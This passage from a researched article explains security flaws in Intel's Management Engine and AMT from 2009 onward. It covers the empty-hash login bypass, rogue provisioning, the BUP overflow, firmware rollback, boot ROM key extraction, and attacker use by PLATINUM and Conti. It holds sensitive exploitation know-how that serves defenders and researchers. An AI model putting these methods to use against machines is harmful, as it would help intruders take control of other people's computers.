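An intruder sends an empty answer instead. Because its length is zero, `strncmp` compares no characters, finds no difference and returns zero. AMT treats that as a match and logs the intruder in as admin.

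Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed this flaw. A browser always sends a full-length hash, so the right password works and wrong ones fail. The error appears only when someone changes the message after the browser has composed it. Embedi's researchers used a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and AMT, to blank out the hash. In a later demonstration, they typed a password shorter than the eight characters AMT requires and still got in.

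Finding the faulty line took moderate knowledge of the firmware. Malyutin's team read in Intel's documentation that the admin account always uses digest authentication, and searched the firmware for words that appear in digest logins, such as "cnonce". The search led to a single function in the module that handles network traffic. They worked on firmware version 9.0.30.1482, an older ARC version for which other researchers had already rebuilt the Huffman tables.

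Intel and Embedi withheld the details at first to give PC makers time to distribute a fix, but they stayed secret for only about three days. Tenable's *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability* (2017) recounts how researchers at the company, which makes software that scans for security flaws, worked out the flaw from hints. Embedi had called it a "logical" flaw, and the Tenable team remembered an earlier case in which an attacker could control how much of a password a program compared. They sent AMT only part of the correct hash, and it let them in. It also accepted a single character in place of the full hash, and even an empty one. Tenable contacted Intel on May 3, and Intel confirmed the next day that this was the same flaw.

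Anyone could have run Tenable's experiment on a business PC at any time in the previous seven years. The flaw seems to have gone unnoticed mainly because few people were looking.

### What an intruder gained

An intruder who logged in this way had full administrator control of AMT and could change BIOS settings or delete the operating system.

Matthew Garrett, a Linux firmware developer who blogs as mjg59, pointed out that an intruder could start the PC from their own operating system and read the disk. Disk encryption would help only partly, because on a typical Linux machine the intruder could alter an unsigned start-up file to save the owner's passphrase the next time the owner typed it, then retrieve it later.

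The flaw did not let an intruder run their own code on the Management Engine. The EFF, a digital rights group, explained that an intruder therefore could not read the PC's memory directly and had to work through AMT's normal features. SemiAccurate's *Remote security exploit in all 2008+ Intel platforms* (2017), which broke the news, obscured this limit by describing an engine that can read and write any memory on the system without leaving a log. Outside researchers believe the hardware can do roughly this, but a stolen AMT login does not provide that access.

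According to Dmitry Evdokimov, Embedi's chief technology officer, an intruder who uses these AMT features can't easily hide it from the person at the PC. An intruder running code on the engine itself could presumably be much harder to notice, and removing the code would be harder than changing AMT's settings.

### Which machines were exposed

The network attack could work only if AMT was enabled and provisioned on the PC and the attacker could reach it.

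The first condition excludes most PCs. According to Garrett, AMT needs a supported processor, chipset and network hardware, and firmware in which the PC maker has included AMT. The second condition excludes many more, because PC makers commonly shipped AMT enabled but not provisioned. When Tenable's researchers looked for a machine to test, they found a Dell PC that supported AMT, but they had to install extra software and provision it before they could test the attack. However, a PC maker could provision AMT before delivery, so a buyer might have had it running without ever setting it up.

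SemiAccurate wrote that "literally no Intel box" of the previous nine years was free of risk. Garrett answered that most Intel systems do not have AMT, and that most of those with it do not have it switched on. He gave no figures and said he was "not hugely" certain about the details, but Intel's advisory supports his first claim. It excludes consumer PCs with consumer firmware and servers that run Intel's separate server firmware.

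Outsiders could measure only the third condition, reachability. The search engine Shodan scans the internet for devices that answer on particular ports. Embedi's *Intel AMT vulnerability. Life after CVE-2017-5689* (2017) gives a Shodan count of 6,378 internet addresses with AMT on May 2, the day after the announcement. HD Moore, a security researcher at Atredis Partners, told Ars Technica that a search for the two main AMT ports found fewer than 7,000 machines. The result depended on the query, and one search that week returned over 8,500.

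These numbers are small for a feature that Intel had sold to businesses around the world for over a decade. They are also not counts of vulnerable PCs, because some of the machines may have had firmware too old to contain the flaw, and Shodan does not list PCs inside company networks, where AMT is mostly used. Garrett therefore thought at first that the flaw would mainly help an intruder already inside a company to spread from one PC to the next.

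A week later, a second post by mjg59 (2017) described a worse case, in which somebody in a café could take over a stranger's company laptop over the wireless network. An administrator can turn on AMT's wireless access with a single setting. While Windows is running, Intel's wireless driver then passes messages to AMT from any network the laptop has joined, and the Windows firewall does not stop them. The attack required a network that let its users' devices connect to each other. Intel's Linux drivers did not seem to pass the messages on.

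Owners could not reliably check from the PC itself whether it was exposed, because AMT's open ports on a wired connection do not show up in the operating system. Tenable advised its customers to scan from another machine on the network.

The severity score of 9.8 is compatible with all this because it doesn't depend on how many PCs meet the conditions. It comes from CVSS, an industry standard for rating flaws, which gives a high score to an attack that is easy, works over a network, needs no password or help from the victim, and does a lot of damage.

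### Users who already had an account

The flaw had a second consequence, which Intel rated 8.4 for severity. Many Windows PCs run a program called the Local Manageability Service (LMS), which lets software on the PC communicate with AMT by passing its messages to the engine. According to Intel's advisory, someone with an account on such a PC but no administrator rights could use the flaw to provision AMT with settings of their choice. This gave them control of the whole machine.

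This weakens the second condition above, because an attacker who could run a program on the PC could provision AMT themselves. The local attack still required a PC with Intel's management features and LMS, and PC makers decided whether to preinstall LMS. The EFF at first described the local attack as a separate flaw, but corrected this after Intel explained that both attacks came from the same error. Intel Small Business Technology, a simpler relative of AMT, was vulnerable only to the local attack.

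Embedi's researchers then looked for ways to activate AMT on PCs that officially did not have it. They found that PCs with and without the vPro brand could contain identical engine firmware, and wrote a tool that sent the set-up commands to the engine from Windows. The tool worked on some boards without vPro, including a Gigabyte desktop board with a version 8 engine. An intruder who used the tool could later log in with an empty answer, even though the tool had set a random password that nobody knew.

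The tool worked only on PCs with the larger, 5-megabyte version of the firmware, and the researchers had not made it work on the newer chipsets that use version 11. It could not provide remote control of the screen on PCs whose processors lacked vPro. It also used its own kernel drivers, which normally require administrator rights to install, so it was more useful for keeping control of a PC than for gaining it. Intel appears to have been right to exclude PCs with consumer firmware, but a PC without a vPro sticker did not necessarily have that firmware.

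### 2008 or 2010

Many reports dated the flaw to 2008, and some still do. The first affected business PCs in fact went on sale in 2010.

The earlier date comes from SemiAccurate, which wrote that the flaw affected every Intel platform from Nehalem in 2008 to Kaby Lake in 2017. The first chips with the Nehalem processor design did appear in 2008, but the flaw is in the engine's firmware, and the same article lists the affected versions as 6.0 to 11.6. Intel's advisory gives the same range, matches it to the first through seventh generations of Core processors, and adds that versions before 6 are not affected.

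Version 6 of AMT arrived with a new line of business processors, which Intel launched on February 4, 2010 (Intel, 2010). In its press release, Intel described these processors as based on the Nehalem design, which probably explains the confusion. Business PCs sold in 2008 and 2009 had earlier versions of AMT, which did not contain this error. Embedi also said that no affected firmware was in use before 2010, according to Threatpost.

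### A certificate for 60 euros

The earlier versions also had problems. In 2010 Vassilios Ververis, a master's student in a security research group in Berlin, found that a stranger could take over a machine by setting up its AMT before the owner did.

Ververis's attack used remote provisioning, in which a server sets up AMT over the network. An unprovisioned PC announces itself on a wired network and looks for such a server, by default for 24 hours. AMT accepts a server only if its certificate comes from one of a handful of issuers whose fingerprints Intel had stored in the firmware, including VeriSign, Comodo and Go Daddy.

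These companies sell certificates to the public. Ververis registered a domain name, sent Go Daddy proof of identity and a bank or credit card statement, and entered "Intel(R) Client Setup Certificate" in one field of the application. The certificate cost 60.23 euros before tax, and Intel's provisioning software was free to download. With the certificate, the software and control over the servers that assign addresses and names on a local network, Ververis could provision any suitable PC connected to that network, reusing the same certificate each time.

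The cryptography worked as Intel had intended. The certificate showed only that Ververis owned a certain domain name, which is what such issuers check. Nobody in the process checked whether Ververis had any right to manage the PC.

Ververis also tried the attack on three laptops, one from Fujitsu and two from Lenovo, after disabling AMT in the BIOS. It still worked, even on firmware that was only weeks old, and when Ververis later enabled AMT, the attacker's settings were in place. In 2017, Evdokimov and the EFF both advised worried owners to disable AMT in the BIOS. That may well have been enough by then, since Ververis's laptops all had version 4 of the engine, but the result is a good reason to test such a switch before relying on it.

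The thesis also criticized the digest login, seven years before Malyutin found the error in it. If AMT was not using encryption, an eavesdropper who recorded a single login could try passwords on another computer until one produced the same hash. An eight-core server could test about 22 million passwords a second. For some functions, such as starting the PC from a remote disk, AMT sent the password itself in plain text instead of a hash, as an Intel engineer had acknowledged on a blog in 2008. Ververis could not have found the empty-answer flaw on those laptops because their firmware did not have it. Intel introduced the flaw with version 6, in the year the thesis appeared.

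Positive Technologies' *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* lists only three vulnerabilities in the engine published up to that point, including Ververis's attack and the 2017 login flaw. Both gave a stranger administrator access to AMT, and neither required breaking Intel's signature on the firmware.

### Seven years

Malyutin discovered the flaw in mid-February 2017, just over seven years after the first affected PCs launched on February 4, 2010. The public learned of it seven years and almost three months after the launch. Over that time Intel released six major versions of the firmware, from 6 to 11, and replaced the engine's processor and operating system, but the error remained in every version.

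The flaw went unreported for seven years, though somebody may have known about it earlier. SemiAccurate wrote that it had found the flaw more than five years before and had repeatedly urged Intel to fix it, but it never published details that would let others check this. Threatpost also quoted a researcher who had noticed people scanning the internet for AMT's ports in April, before the announcement. Evdokimov said this might be a coincidence.

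The secrecy of the firmware probably contributed to the delay. The mistake is simple, and a C programmer reviewing the source code would have had a fair chance of noticing it. Without the source code, outsiders had to unpack and disassemble the firmware, or think of sending AMT a malformed login. Intel's own programmers could read the source code all along, but for seven years they either missed the error or did not fix it.

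Intel's decision to keep AMT from listening on the network until somebody provisions it limited the damage. Most owners of Intel PCs never had a provisioned AMT, so the faulty line could not let anyone into their machines over the network. If AMT had listened by default, the same error would have exposed a large share of the world's business computers.

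## Flaws that let outsiders run code inside the engine

The AMT login flaw gave an intruder an administrator's powers but did not let them run their own code on the Management Engine. Researchers first did that in 2009, and did it again on much newer chips in 2017. An attacker who runs code on the engine is not limited to AMT's features and can use whatever the engine can reach, including the PC's main memory and the keys that identify the engine to outsiders. Most of these attacks require far more access to the PC than the login flaw did, often physical access, but some of the flaws they exploit are much harder to repair.

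### The 2009 demonstration

A rootkit is malicious software that hides from the people and programs that might remove it. In *Introducing Ring -3 Rootkits*, presented at the Black Hat conference in July 2009, Tereshkin and Wojtczuk of Invisible Things Lab showed that one could run on the engine of a PC with Intel's Q35 chipset.

On that PC, the engine kept code and data in the top 16 megabytes of main memory, which the chipset hid from the main processor. The chipset could also move blocks of memory to different addresses so that none was wasted. The researchers used this feature to give the hidden region a second, unprotected address, and then changed the engine's code while it ran. Intel's signature protected the firmware in the flash chip but not the copy in memory.

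Turning AMT off did not stop the attack. Some AMT code ran regardless of the BIOS setting, and the researchers attached their own code to a function that the engine called regularly. Their code could read and write the PC's main memory, and it stayed active while the PC was asleep.

The researchers also found that their code could not get into the Xen hypervisor's memory when Xen used VT-d to protect it. This supports Skochinsky and Corna over Rutkowska on whether VT-d constrains the engine. According to an Intel white paper (2020), properly configured VT-d also blocks a compromised engine on newer chips. However, Tereshkin and Wojtczuk noted that code on the engine could instead force the PC to restart from a disk image of the attacker's choice and tamper with the hypervisor that way. VT-d therefore makes a compromised engine less dangerous, but the owner still needs a way to check what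 the PC loads at start-up.

Patrick Stewin, a doctoral student in Berlin, built a keystroke logger called DAGGER that ran inside the engine of a Q35 machine. It captured keystrokes by searching the PC's main memory. *Detecting Peripheral-based Attacks on the Host Memory* (Stewin 2014) describes versions for Windows and Linux. By 2013 DAGGER could survive a restart and use the engine's own network channel, according to the abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Persistent, Stealthy, Remote-controlled Dedicated Hardware Malware*.

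Antivirus programs could not find DAGGER because they run on the main processor and do not examine the engine. But DAGGER had to read main memory, which created traffic on the memory bus. Stewin wrote a second program, BARM, that monitored this traffic from the main processor. It detected and stopped DAGGER immediately, with a negligible effect on the PC's speed. However, BARM would presumably miss code that stole keys from the engine's private memory without accessing main memory.

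Intel released a BIOS update for the Q35 flaw. Tereshkin and Wojtczuk replied that malware could reinstall the older BIOS with one extra restart and without the user's consent. Their attack did not work on the newer Q45 chipset, where Intel seemed to have added protection for the engine's memory. Later engines encrypt the pages they place in main memory and keep a checksum for each one, so they can detect changes.

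### Eight flaws in one advisory

On June 27, 2017, Ermolov and Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported to Intel another way to run code on the engine. At the time, the Q35 attack was the only publicly known one. Intel confirmed the new flaw on July 17 and paid them a bounty later that month. It then reviewed the rest of the firmware and found more flaws. Intel's November 20 advisory (Intel, 2017), usually called SA-00086, lists eight flaws.

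These flaws affect three related families of firmware: the Management Engine in PCs, Server Platform Services (SPS) in servers, and the Trusted Execution Engine (TXE) in low-power chips.

| Firmware | Running code on the engine (severity 8.2) | Reading protected content (7.5) | Running code with AMT's privileges (6.7 and 7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management Engine 11 | CVE-2017-5705 | CVE-2017-5708 | CVE-2017-5711 and 5712 |
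| SPS 4.0 | CVE-2017-5706 | CVE-2017-5709 | None listed |
| TXE 3.0 | CVE-2017-5707 | CVE-2017-5710 | None listed |
| Management Engine 6 to 10, business versions | None listed | None listed | CVE-2017-5711 and 5712 |

The most serious flaws, which gave an attacker control of the engine itself, began with engine version 11 and the sixth generation of Intel's Core processors. They also affected several lines of Xeon server and workstation processors, the Atom C3000, and the Apollo Lake family of low-power chips. The advisory covers the first through eighth generations of Core processors, which makes these flaws look more widespread than they were. PCs from the first five generations have engine versions 6 to 10, which contain only the two AMT flaws, and only in the business versions.

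Intel credits Ermolov and Goryachy with the initial finding behind CVE-2017-5705, 5706 and 5707. Its advisory describes these as kernel errors, but the error the researchers found was in BUP, the module that starts the hardware and runs outside the kernel.

### How an unsigned file gave control of BUP

A program usually sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, for data it is about to read. If the data is longer than the buffer and the program does not check its length, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If the overwritten memory determines which instructions the program runs next, whoever wrote the data can take control of the program.

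BUP made this mistake when it prepared a debugging component. It read a settings file into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the file would fit. Intel signs the engine's code but had not signed this file, so anyone able to write to the right part of the flash chip could replace it with a longer one. Genuine Intel code would then overwrite its own memory when it read the file.

Intel had prepared for this kind of error. BUP placed a random number beyond the buffer and checked it before finishing the task, so that it could stop if an overflow had changed the number. The check came too late, because BUP had already used other data that the overflow reached. Intel had also made that area of memory non-executable, so the processor would not run code placed there. The researchers got around this by reusing fragments of Intel's own code.

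The error was especially serious because it was in BUP. Before version 12, BUP was one of the few processes allowed to start others. It checked their signatures and could give them more privileges than it had itself. An attacker who controlled BUP could therefore run their own code with the highest privileges, and the isolation between the engine's modules did little to contain it.

The team also looked for a way around the signature check. They considered using a fake flash chip that would supply genuine firmware during the check and altered firmware afterwards. This would not have worked, because the engine copies the data before checking it and, if it reads the data again, confirms that nothing has changed. The researchers did find errors in how the engine processed some signed data, but only someone with Intel's private key could exploit them. They instead got in through a file that Intel's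 cryptography did not cover.

Ermolov and Goryachy gave three demonstrations at Black Hat Europe on December 6, 2017. They ran a small program of their own on the engine, turned on AMT on a PC without vPro, and connected to the engine through JTAG, an interface for debugging chips. The JTAG connection let them read the memory of every process and control all the devices in the PCH. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer, or Running Unsigned Code in Intel* (2017), the accompanying paper, reports that only the engine has full access to about 50 internal devices.

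They also reported extracting some of the engine's encryption keys and bypassing Boot Guard. Because Boot Guard, the built-in TPM and video copy protection all depend on the engine, one error in BUP put all three at risk.

### Why the off switches did not help

Turning AMT off did not protect against the BUP flaw, because BUP runs at every start on every affected PC, with or without AMT. Setting the HAP bit did not help either, because BUP reads the settings file before the engine halts. Switching off AMT, or halting the engine before it loads AMT, should have protected against the two AMT flaws.

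Most people were protected by the level of access an attacker needed. In its answers to customers, Intel explains that the access required depended on whether the PC maker had locked the flash descriptor, the settings that control who may write to each part of the flash chip. If the descriptor was locked, an attacker had to open the PC and attach a programming device to the chip. If the maker had left it unlocked, as many had, malware with kernel-level control of the operating system could carry out the attack. Only CVE-2017-5712 could be exploited directly over a network, and it required an AMT administrator's password.

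Ermolov and Goryachy thought an attack on BUP could also work remotely if AMT was active, the attacker could log in to it, and the BIOS offered an accessible setting that unlocked the flash chip. The login flaw from May could let the attacker log in on a PC that still had it. A remote attack would need several weaknesses at once, so it seems much less likely than an attack by somebody with physical access to the machine, such as a dishonest supplier, a repair technician or the owner.

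### Putting the old firmware back

Intel sent corrected firmware to PC makers, who had to adapt it and pass it on. Intel said it could not offer a single update because the makers customize the firmware. Even an updated PC was not safe from someone who could write to its flash chip, because they could reinstall an older version.

Ermolov and Goryachy concluded that the update "doesn't help", because an attacker could put back the vulnerable firmware along with the oversized settings file. This is called rollback. It works because the boot ROM on these chips checks that Intel signed the firmware but not whether it is the latest version, and Intel's signature on an old version stays valid.

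That claim is only slightly too strong. The attack requires write access to the flash chip, and whoever has that can usually replace the code as easily as the settings. But the update would stop an attacker who could change the settings file and not the rest of the firmware. It also fixed the AMT flaw that was exploitable over a network, and an attacker without access to the flash chip cannot undo that fix.

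Even after a rollback, an attacker who controls the PC cannot make it pass as an updated one unless they have also broken the boot ROM. Each release has a security version number, which Intel raises after a serious flaw. The boot ROM uses this number to derive some of the engine's keys, and Intel's servers send replacement attestation keys only to firmware with the higher number. Reinstalled old firmware therefore cannot obtain the new keys, and a streaming service that has stopped accepting the old ones can reject it.

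A chip can block rollback by permanently recording the lowest version it will accept. Intel planned to store the security version number in one-time fuses starting with version 12, according to a Register article quoted in a comment on DSHR's Blog's *Intel's "Management Engine"* (2017). Once a fuse has burned, neither an attacker nor the owner can reinstall firmware with a lower number.

Whether a PC has this protection depends on its chipset. Intel's white paper lists it for the version 12 chipsets, if the BIOS supports it. Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, two families of low-power chips, have it only if the manufacturer turned it on during production. The chipsets for Skylake and Kaby Lake, the sixth and seventh generations of Core processors, lack it, and no firmware update can add it. Owners of those PCs can prevent rollback only by keeping attackers away from the flash chip.

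### An error in the boot ROM

The next major flaw, CVE-2019-0090, was in the boot ROM. Other components of the PCH, such as the hub that handles sensors, can exchange data with the engine directly. A circuit called an IOMMU controls which of them may read or write the engine's private memory. On affected chips, the IOMMU is off when the engine starts, and the boot ROM turns it on after several hundred microseconds. An attacker who already controls another component can use that interval to read the engine's memory or interfere with the ROM, which handles the chip's most important keys.

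SecurityWeek reported that Intel first heard of the flaw from a partner and disclosed it in May 2019. Intel's advisory listed more than a dozen flaws, and this one had a severity score of 7.1, according to TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn*. The flaw became widely known only in March 2020, after Positive Technologies found it independently and pointed out that no firmware update could fix it.

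Intel could still make the flaw harder to use. On the version 12 chipsets, updated firmware blocks messages from other components before the engine sleeps or resets, and allows them again once the IOMMU is on. The ROM still contains the error, but the firmware blocks the known ways to exploit it. Mark Ermolov told TechTarget that Intel had blocked the route through the sensor hub and that others would soon turn up. By June 2020 Intel had also blocked another route, which it numbered CVE-2020-0566, through a USB debugging connection on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

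These measures also depend on preventing rollback to older firmware. According to Intel's white paper, the latest firmware blocks the known attacks unless somebody physically reinstalls a version that still has the SA-00086 flaws. On a PC without rollback protection, an attacker can therefore use the older error in BUP to get past the defense against the ROM error.

Intel fixed the flaw properly by changing the silicon so that the IOMMU is on from the start in Ice Lake, Comet Lake and later platforms. Positive Technologies advised people worried about the flaw to consider moving to tenth-generation or newer processors.

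The flaw was difficult to exploit. According to Intel, Positive Technologies demonstrated it on a PC whose manufacturer had not completed the final lockdown, which let the researchers load their own firmware into the sensor hub. They read out the boot ROM this way, but they never built a reliable method for stealing the keys with this flaw, because the attack depended on precise timing and often failed.

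### What the chipset key protects

Much of the alarm concerned the "chipset key", which, despite its name, is specific to each chip. The boot ROM derives the engine's other keys from it. A second key, the fuse encryption key, is the same for a whole generation.

Some of the derived keys encrypt the engine's stored files, some protect code and data that the engine moves out of its private memory, and one helps create the identity of the built-in TPM. For attestation through Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel burns a separate private key into each chip's fuses.

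Intel encrypts the chipset key and the EPID key with the fuse encryption key before burning them into the chip's fuses. Somebody who dissected a chip and read its fuses under an electron microscope would therefore get only encrypted data.

An attacker who steals and decrypts one chip's secrets can read data that the PC's engine has encrypted and make another computer pass as that PC. Positive Technologies warned that people could do this to their own PCs to copy protected films. A service that requests attestation cannot detect the fraud, because a copied key produces the same valid signatures as the original. Attestation is therefore reliable only if the key has never left the chip.

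Intel's usual remedy is to replace the EPID keys and revoke the old ones, one at a time or for a whole group of chips. After an attack on the boot ROM, however, Intel may not know which keys to revoke, because the theft leaves no trace, according to Positive Technologies. Intel also concedes that it can no longer deliver replacements securely, because an attacker who has the chipset key can calculate the keys that protect the delivery.

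The service can then stop trusting every chip that might be affected, but this also penalizes honest owners. Intel accepts such an outcome for copy protection in its white paper, which says that film providers might permanently stop trusting the engine's protection and that playback could drop from high to standard definition.

Finding the generation-wide key once would remove a layer of protection from every chip in that generation. An attacker would still need the encrypted secrets from each chip, so the key alone would not expose every chip at once.

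Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed* reports that the company did this for two generations, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, and published both keys. To reach the encrypted secrets, the researchers used another flaw, CVE-2021-0146, in which briefly disturbing the chip's voltage undermines the controls on debugging. A mistake in how the engine stored the generation-wide key then let them recover it. Intel had a more secure storage mode, which the researchers think would have worked without any loss of function. An update cannot change which mode the engine uses because that choice is in the boot ROM.

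Intel no longer makes these chips, but many are still in use in cars, e-readers and small PCs. Positive Technologies warned that a supplier or repairer could plant code in the engine without soldering or altering the hardware, and said that Intel had rejected its report. In August 2024, Positive Technologies researchers also announced that they had extracted a root key for SGX, an Intel feature that isolates sensitive programs on the main processor. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had used old flaws on machines in their physical possession, which lacked current updates and the recommended flash protection. It added that the flaws affected only four older platforms and that the SGX key was still encrypted.

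Intel is right that these attacks require physical access and apply to few platforms. Intel's last point does not offer reassurance about the engine's own keys on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, because Positive Technologies has published the keys that decrypt them.

### Flaws reported up to 2026

Intel has continued to disclose flaws in the engine and AMT. It announced three in July 2018 and another that September, then published a long advisory in May 2019. Yearly totals are weak evidence of whether the engine was becoming safer, because one mistake can receive several CVE numbers and the count depends heavily on how many people are looking. Ermolov and Goryachy's finding in BUP, for example, received three numbers, one for each family of firmware. Outsiders had found one way to run code on the engine by early 2017, when few of them could read its firmware, and Intel's own review that year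 found several flaws that nobody had reported.

Intel (2026) writes in its annual security report that from 2023 to 2025 its main competitor, AMD, reported seven times as many flaws as Intel in its root-of-trust firmware, the software that the rest of a platform's security depends on. Intel also says that outside researchers found ten flaws in AMD platforms with new processors released since 2023, and one in Intel's. These numbers come from a marketing document and cover more than the Management Engine. The sevenfold ratio also doesn't show how many flaws each company reported, which could be seven and one or seventy and ten. The numbers are weak evidence that Intel's recent firmware is better than AMD's, and they do not show whether the engine itself has improved.

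Positive Technologies says that newer chips share the weakness in how the engine stores the generation-wide key, but that this would become critical only if somebody found a new way to run code on the engine. This is mildly encouraging, though indirect, evidence about those chips, because the company had been breaking into the engine for years and still treated such a discovery as a future possibility.

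### Which repairs last

A firmware update can repair some of these flaws for good, while others come back with the old firmware or need a new chip.

| What a repair requires | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An update is enough | The AMT flaws exploitable over a network | Nothing with that flaw, unless they can also write to the flash chip |
| An update works until somebody undoes it | The BUP flaw on Skylake and Kaby Lake | Reinstall the old firmware and use the flaw again |
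| Only new silicon removes the flaw | CVE-2019-0090 and the storage of the generation-wide key | Look for a route that Intel's workarounds do not block |

Which row a programming error belongs in can depend on the machine. The BUP flaw also affected Apollo Lake, where an update fixes it only if the manufacturer turned on rollback protection before selling the device. Otherwise, the old firmware will still run. Intel's ability to repair a flaw in 2017 thus depended partly on what chip designers and PC makers had done years earlier.

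Even when an update could fix a flaw, Intel has to choose to write one. It fixed the two AMT flaws in engine versions 8 to 11 but planned no update for versions 6 and 7, which it no longer supported. The oldest business PCs with those two versions were less than eight years old at the time.

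## Attacks and patching in the field

There is far less public evidence of attacks on the Management Engine and AMT than of ways to attack them. An espionage group has used AMT to hide its traffic, and a US government agency lists the 2017 login flaw as one that attackers have used. A ransomware gang worked on code to attack the Management Engine itself, but nobody has shown that it used this code on a victim. Fixes pass through several companies before they reach a PC, and many PCs probably never get them.

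### PLATINUM's hidden channel

PLATINUM is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that has targeted organizations in South and Southeast Asia. Researchers believe a government sponsors the group. In *PLATINUM continues to evolve, find ways to maintain invisibility* (2017), Microsoft reported that a new version of the group's file-transfer program could send data through AMT. Microsoft knew of no earlier malware that had done this, and had seen the new version on only "a handful of victim computers" in Southeast Asia.

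The program used an AMT feature called Serial-over-LAN, which gives the PC a virtual serial port. A serial port is an old type of connector that carries data one bit at a time, and administrators still use serial connections for text-only control of a machine. When software on the PC writes to the virtual port, the engine sends the data over the network to whoever has logged in to AMT, and data can come back the same way.

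A firewall running on the PC could not block these messages, or any other AMT traffic on a wired connection, because the engine sent them with its own networking code. The channel appeared to Windows only as a serial port, and it would have worked even with networking switched off in Windows, as long as the PC was physically connected to the network.

PLATINUM used AMT without exploiting a flaw in it. Its program opened the channel with Intel's own software library for Serial-over-LAN sessions and sent much the same encrypted data as the earlier version had sent over ordinary connections. Microsoft and Intel examined the program together and concluded that it misused a working feature on networks the group had already broken into.

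Serial-over-LAN requires a username and password, and many later accounts say that PLATINUM used factory-default ones. Microsoft did not say that. It did not know how the group had obtained its access, and suggested two possibilities:

- The victim organization was already using AMT, and the group stole its credentials.
- AMT was not provisioned, and the group provisioned it from within Windows, choosing its own username and password.

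The second method requires administrator rights on the PC. It gives access to only some of AMT's features, but Serial-over-LAN is one of them.

The story about default passwords may come from a separate problem that became public in January 2018. Harry Sintonen of the security company F-Secure pointed out that someone left alone with a laptop for a few moments could provision AMT using the default password, if nobody had changed it. According to Boing Boing's *Intel's Management Engine, a secure-computer-within-your-computer, is really, really insecure* (2018), every laptop Sintonen had tested was vulnerable. Intel said PC makers could prevent the attack by protecting AMT's setup menu with the BIOS password, as it had recommended.

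PLATINUM's traffic was hidden from the PC but visible elsewhere on the network, where a firewall could have blocked AMT's reserved ports. Microsoft also wrote that its own security product for Windows could distinguish the group's use of Serial-over-LAN from an administrator's. The group could therefore still be detected, although the engine let it get past a defense that many companies rely on.

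### Use of the login flaw

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of security flaws for which it has evidence of attacks. It added the AMT login flaw on January 28, 2022, according to NIST's *CVE-2017-5689 Detail*, and gave federal agencies until July 28 to install the fix. The fix was almost five years old when CISA listed the flaw. According to MITRE's entry *CVE-2017-5689*, CISA still rated exploitation of the flaw as "active" in February 2025 and judged that attackers could automate the attack.

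These records are good evidence that someone has exploited the flaw, but they do not show who did it, when, against whom, or how many PCs the attackers took over.

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of suspicious traffic, recorded a jump in scanning for AMT's main port after Intel announced the flaw. Porter (2017), in *Do you have Intel AMT?*, noted that scanning had also risen in early April, before the announcement. This supports the researcher who had noticed the same rise, but it does not prove that anyone outside Embedi and Intel knew of the flaw. Scanning only finds machines that respond, and security researchers do it as well as attackers.

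There is no recent count of exposed PCs to compare with the several thousand that Shodan found in 2017. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, scanned the internet for remote-management devices and found AMT on only 15 of the 126,151 that answered. But Moore mainly looked for the separate management computers used in servers, so the scan probably missed most exposed AMT machines.

### What Conti built

After the ransomware gang Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian hacker leaked its internal chats and source code, as SecurityWeek's *Leaks Show Conti Ransomware Group Working on Firmware Exploits* recounts. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, examined the chats and found that Conti's programmers had been studying the Management Engine.

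Eclypsium's *Conti Targets Critical Firmware* describes how Conti's programmers looked for undocumented commands and new flaws in the engine by sending many unusual messages to the interface that PC software uses to communicate with it. They also wanted to use the engine to rewrite the flash chip that holds the BIOS. PC makers usually protect the BIOS from changes made within Windows, and the programmers hoped the engine could get around this protection. Malicious code in the BIOS could survive a reinstallation of Windows and run in System Management Mode, where the operating system cannot see it.

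The evidence becomes weaker at each step from research to attack:

| Step | What the leaked chats show |
|---|---|
| Research | Conti was looking for flaws in the engine and for ways to reach the flash chip |
| Working code | Conti had proof-of-concept code by about autumn 2021, including a finished demonstration for System Management Mode |
| Attacks | Eclypsium reported none |

Proof-of-concept code shows that a method can work, often on one test machine. Conti would still have needed a way to run code on the management engines in its victims' PCs. Eclypsium identified no new flaw in the leaks, but noted that many PCs still had old ones.

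Eclypsium also worked out how such an attack might proceed, though these scenarios are its own and not Conti's plans. It examined PC makers' firmware updates and found that, of those that included the flash chip's access settings, 51% let the engine change those settings and 52% gave it access to the BIOS area. Eclypsium described a third route for PCs with stricter settings, in which the engine restarts the main processor and acts before the protections are back on. However, it had not written code to confirm that this would leave an undetectable rootkit.

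Eclypsium expected attackers to use these methods "in the near future if they haven't already". More than four years later, no public report seems to describe a ransomware attack that used them. A gang may have kept such an attack secret, or the methods Conti's programmers found may have worked but not been worth the effort.

### How a fix reaches a PC

Microsoft can send a Windows update directly to most PCs. An update for the Management Engine usually passes through several companies, as a diagram from fwupd, a firmware updater for Linux, shows:

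1. Intel writes the fix and gives it to manufacturers. It released the fix for the login flaw on April 25, 2017, 53 days after Embedi reported the problem.
2. The company that builds the PC or its main board combines Intel's firmware with a BIOS, which often comes from yet another company.
3. The company whose brand is on the PC releases the update for each model, through its website or an update service.
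4. The owner or an IT department installs it.

Any of these companies can delay the update or decide not to produce it, and Intel cannot bypass them. Intel's support page for the eight flaws of November 2017, last reviewed in May 2026, still refers owners to the manufacturer. If Intel does not list the manufacturer, the owner has to ask the company whether an update exists. Rapid7 (2017), a security company, told its customers to contact every supplier of their servers, desktops and laptops and to "stay on top of this".

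Fixes go through even more steps to reach industrial machines. NIST's entry for the login flaw lists more than twenty Siemens products, including industrial PCs and controllers for machine tools. Siemens had to release its own fixes, and then factories had to find a convenient time to restart their equipment. Porter predicted in 2017 that many PCs, including some fairly new ones, would never receive the update.

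Owners also have trouble finding out whether they need a fix. SecurityWeek listed this among the main problems for businesses in May 2017, and the problem persists. *The Future of Platform Security Measurement in Linux* (Pijanowski, 2025) explains that Linux programs determine the engine's state by reading six numeric registers, whose layout changed with version 18. If an owner has disabled the engine, the check can also wrongly report that Boot Guard is not working.

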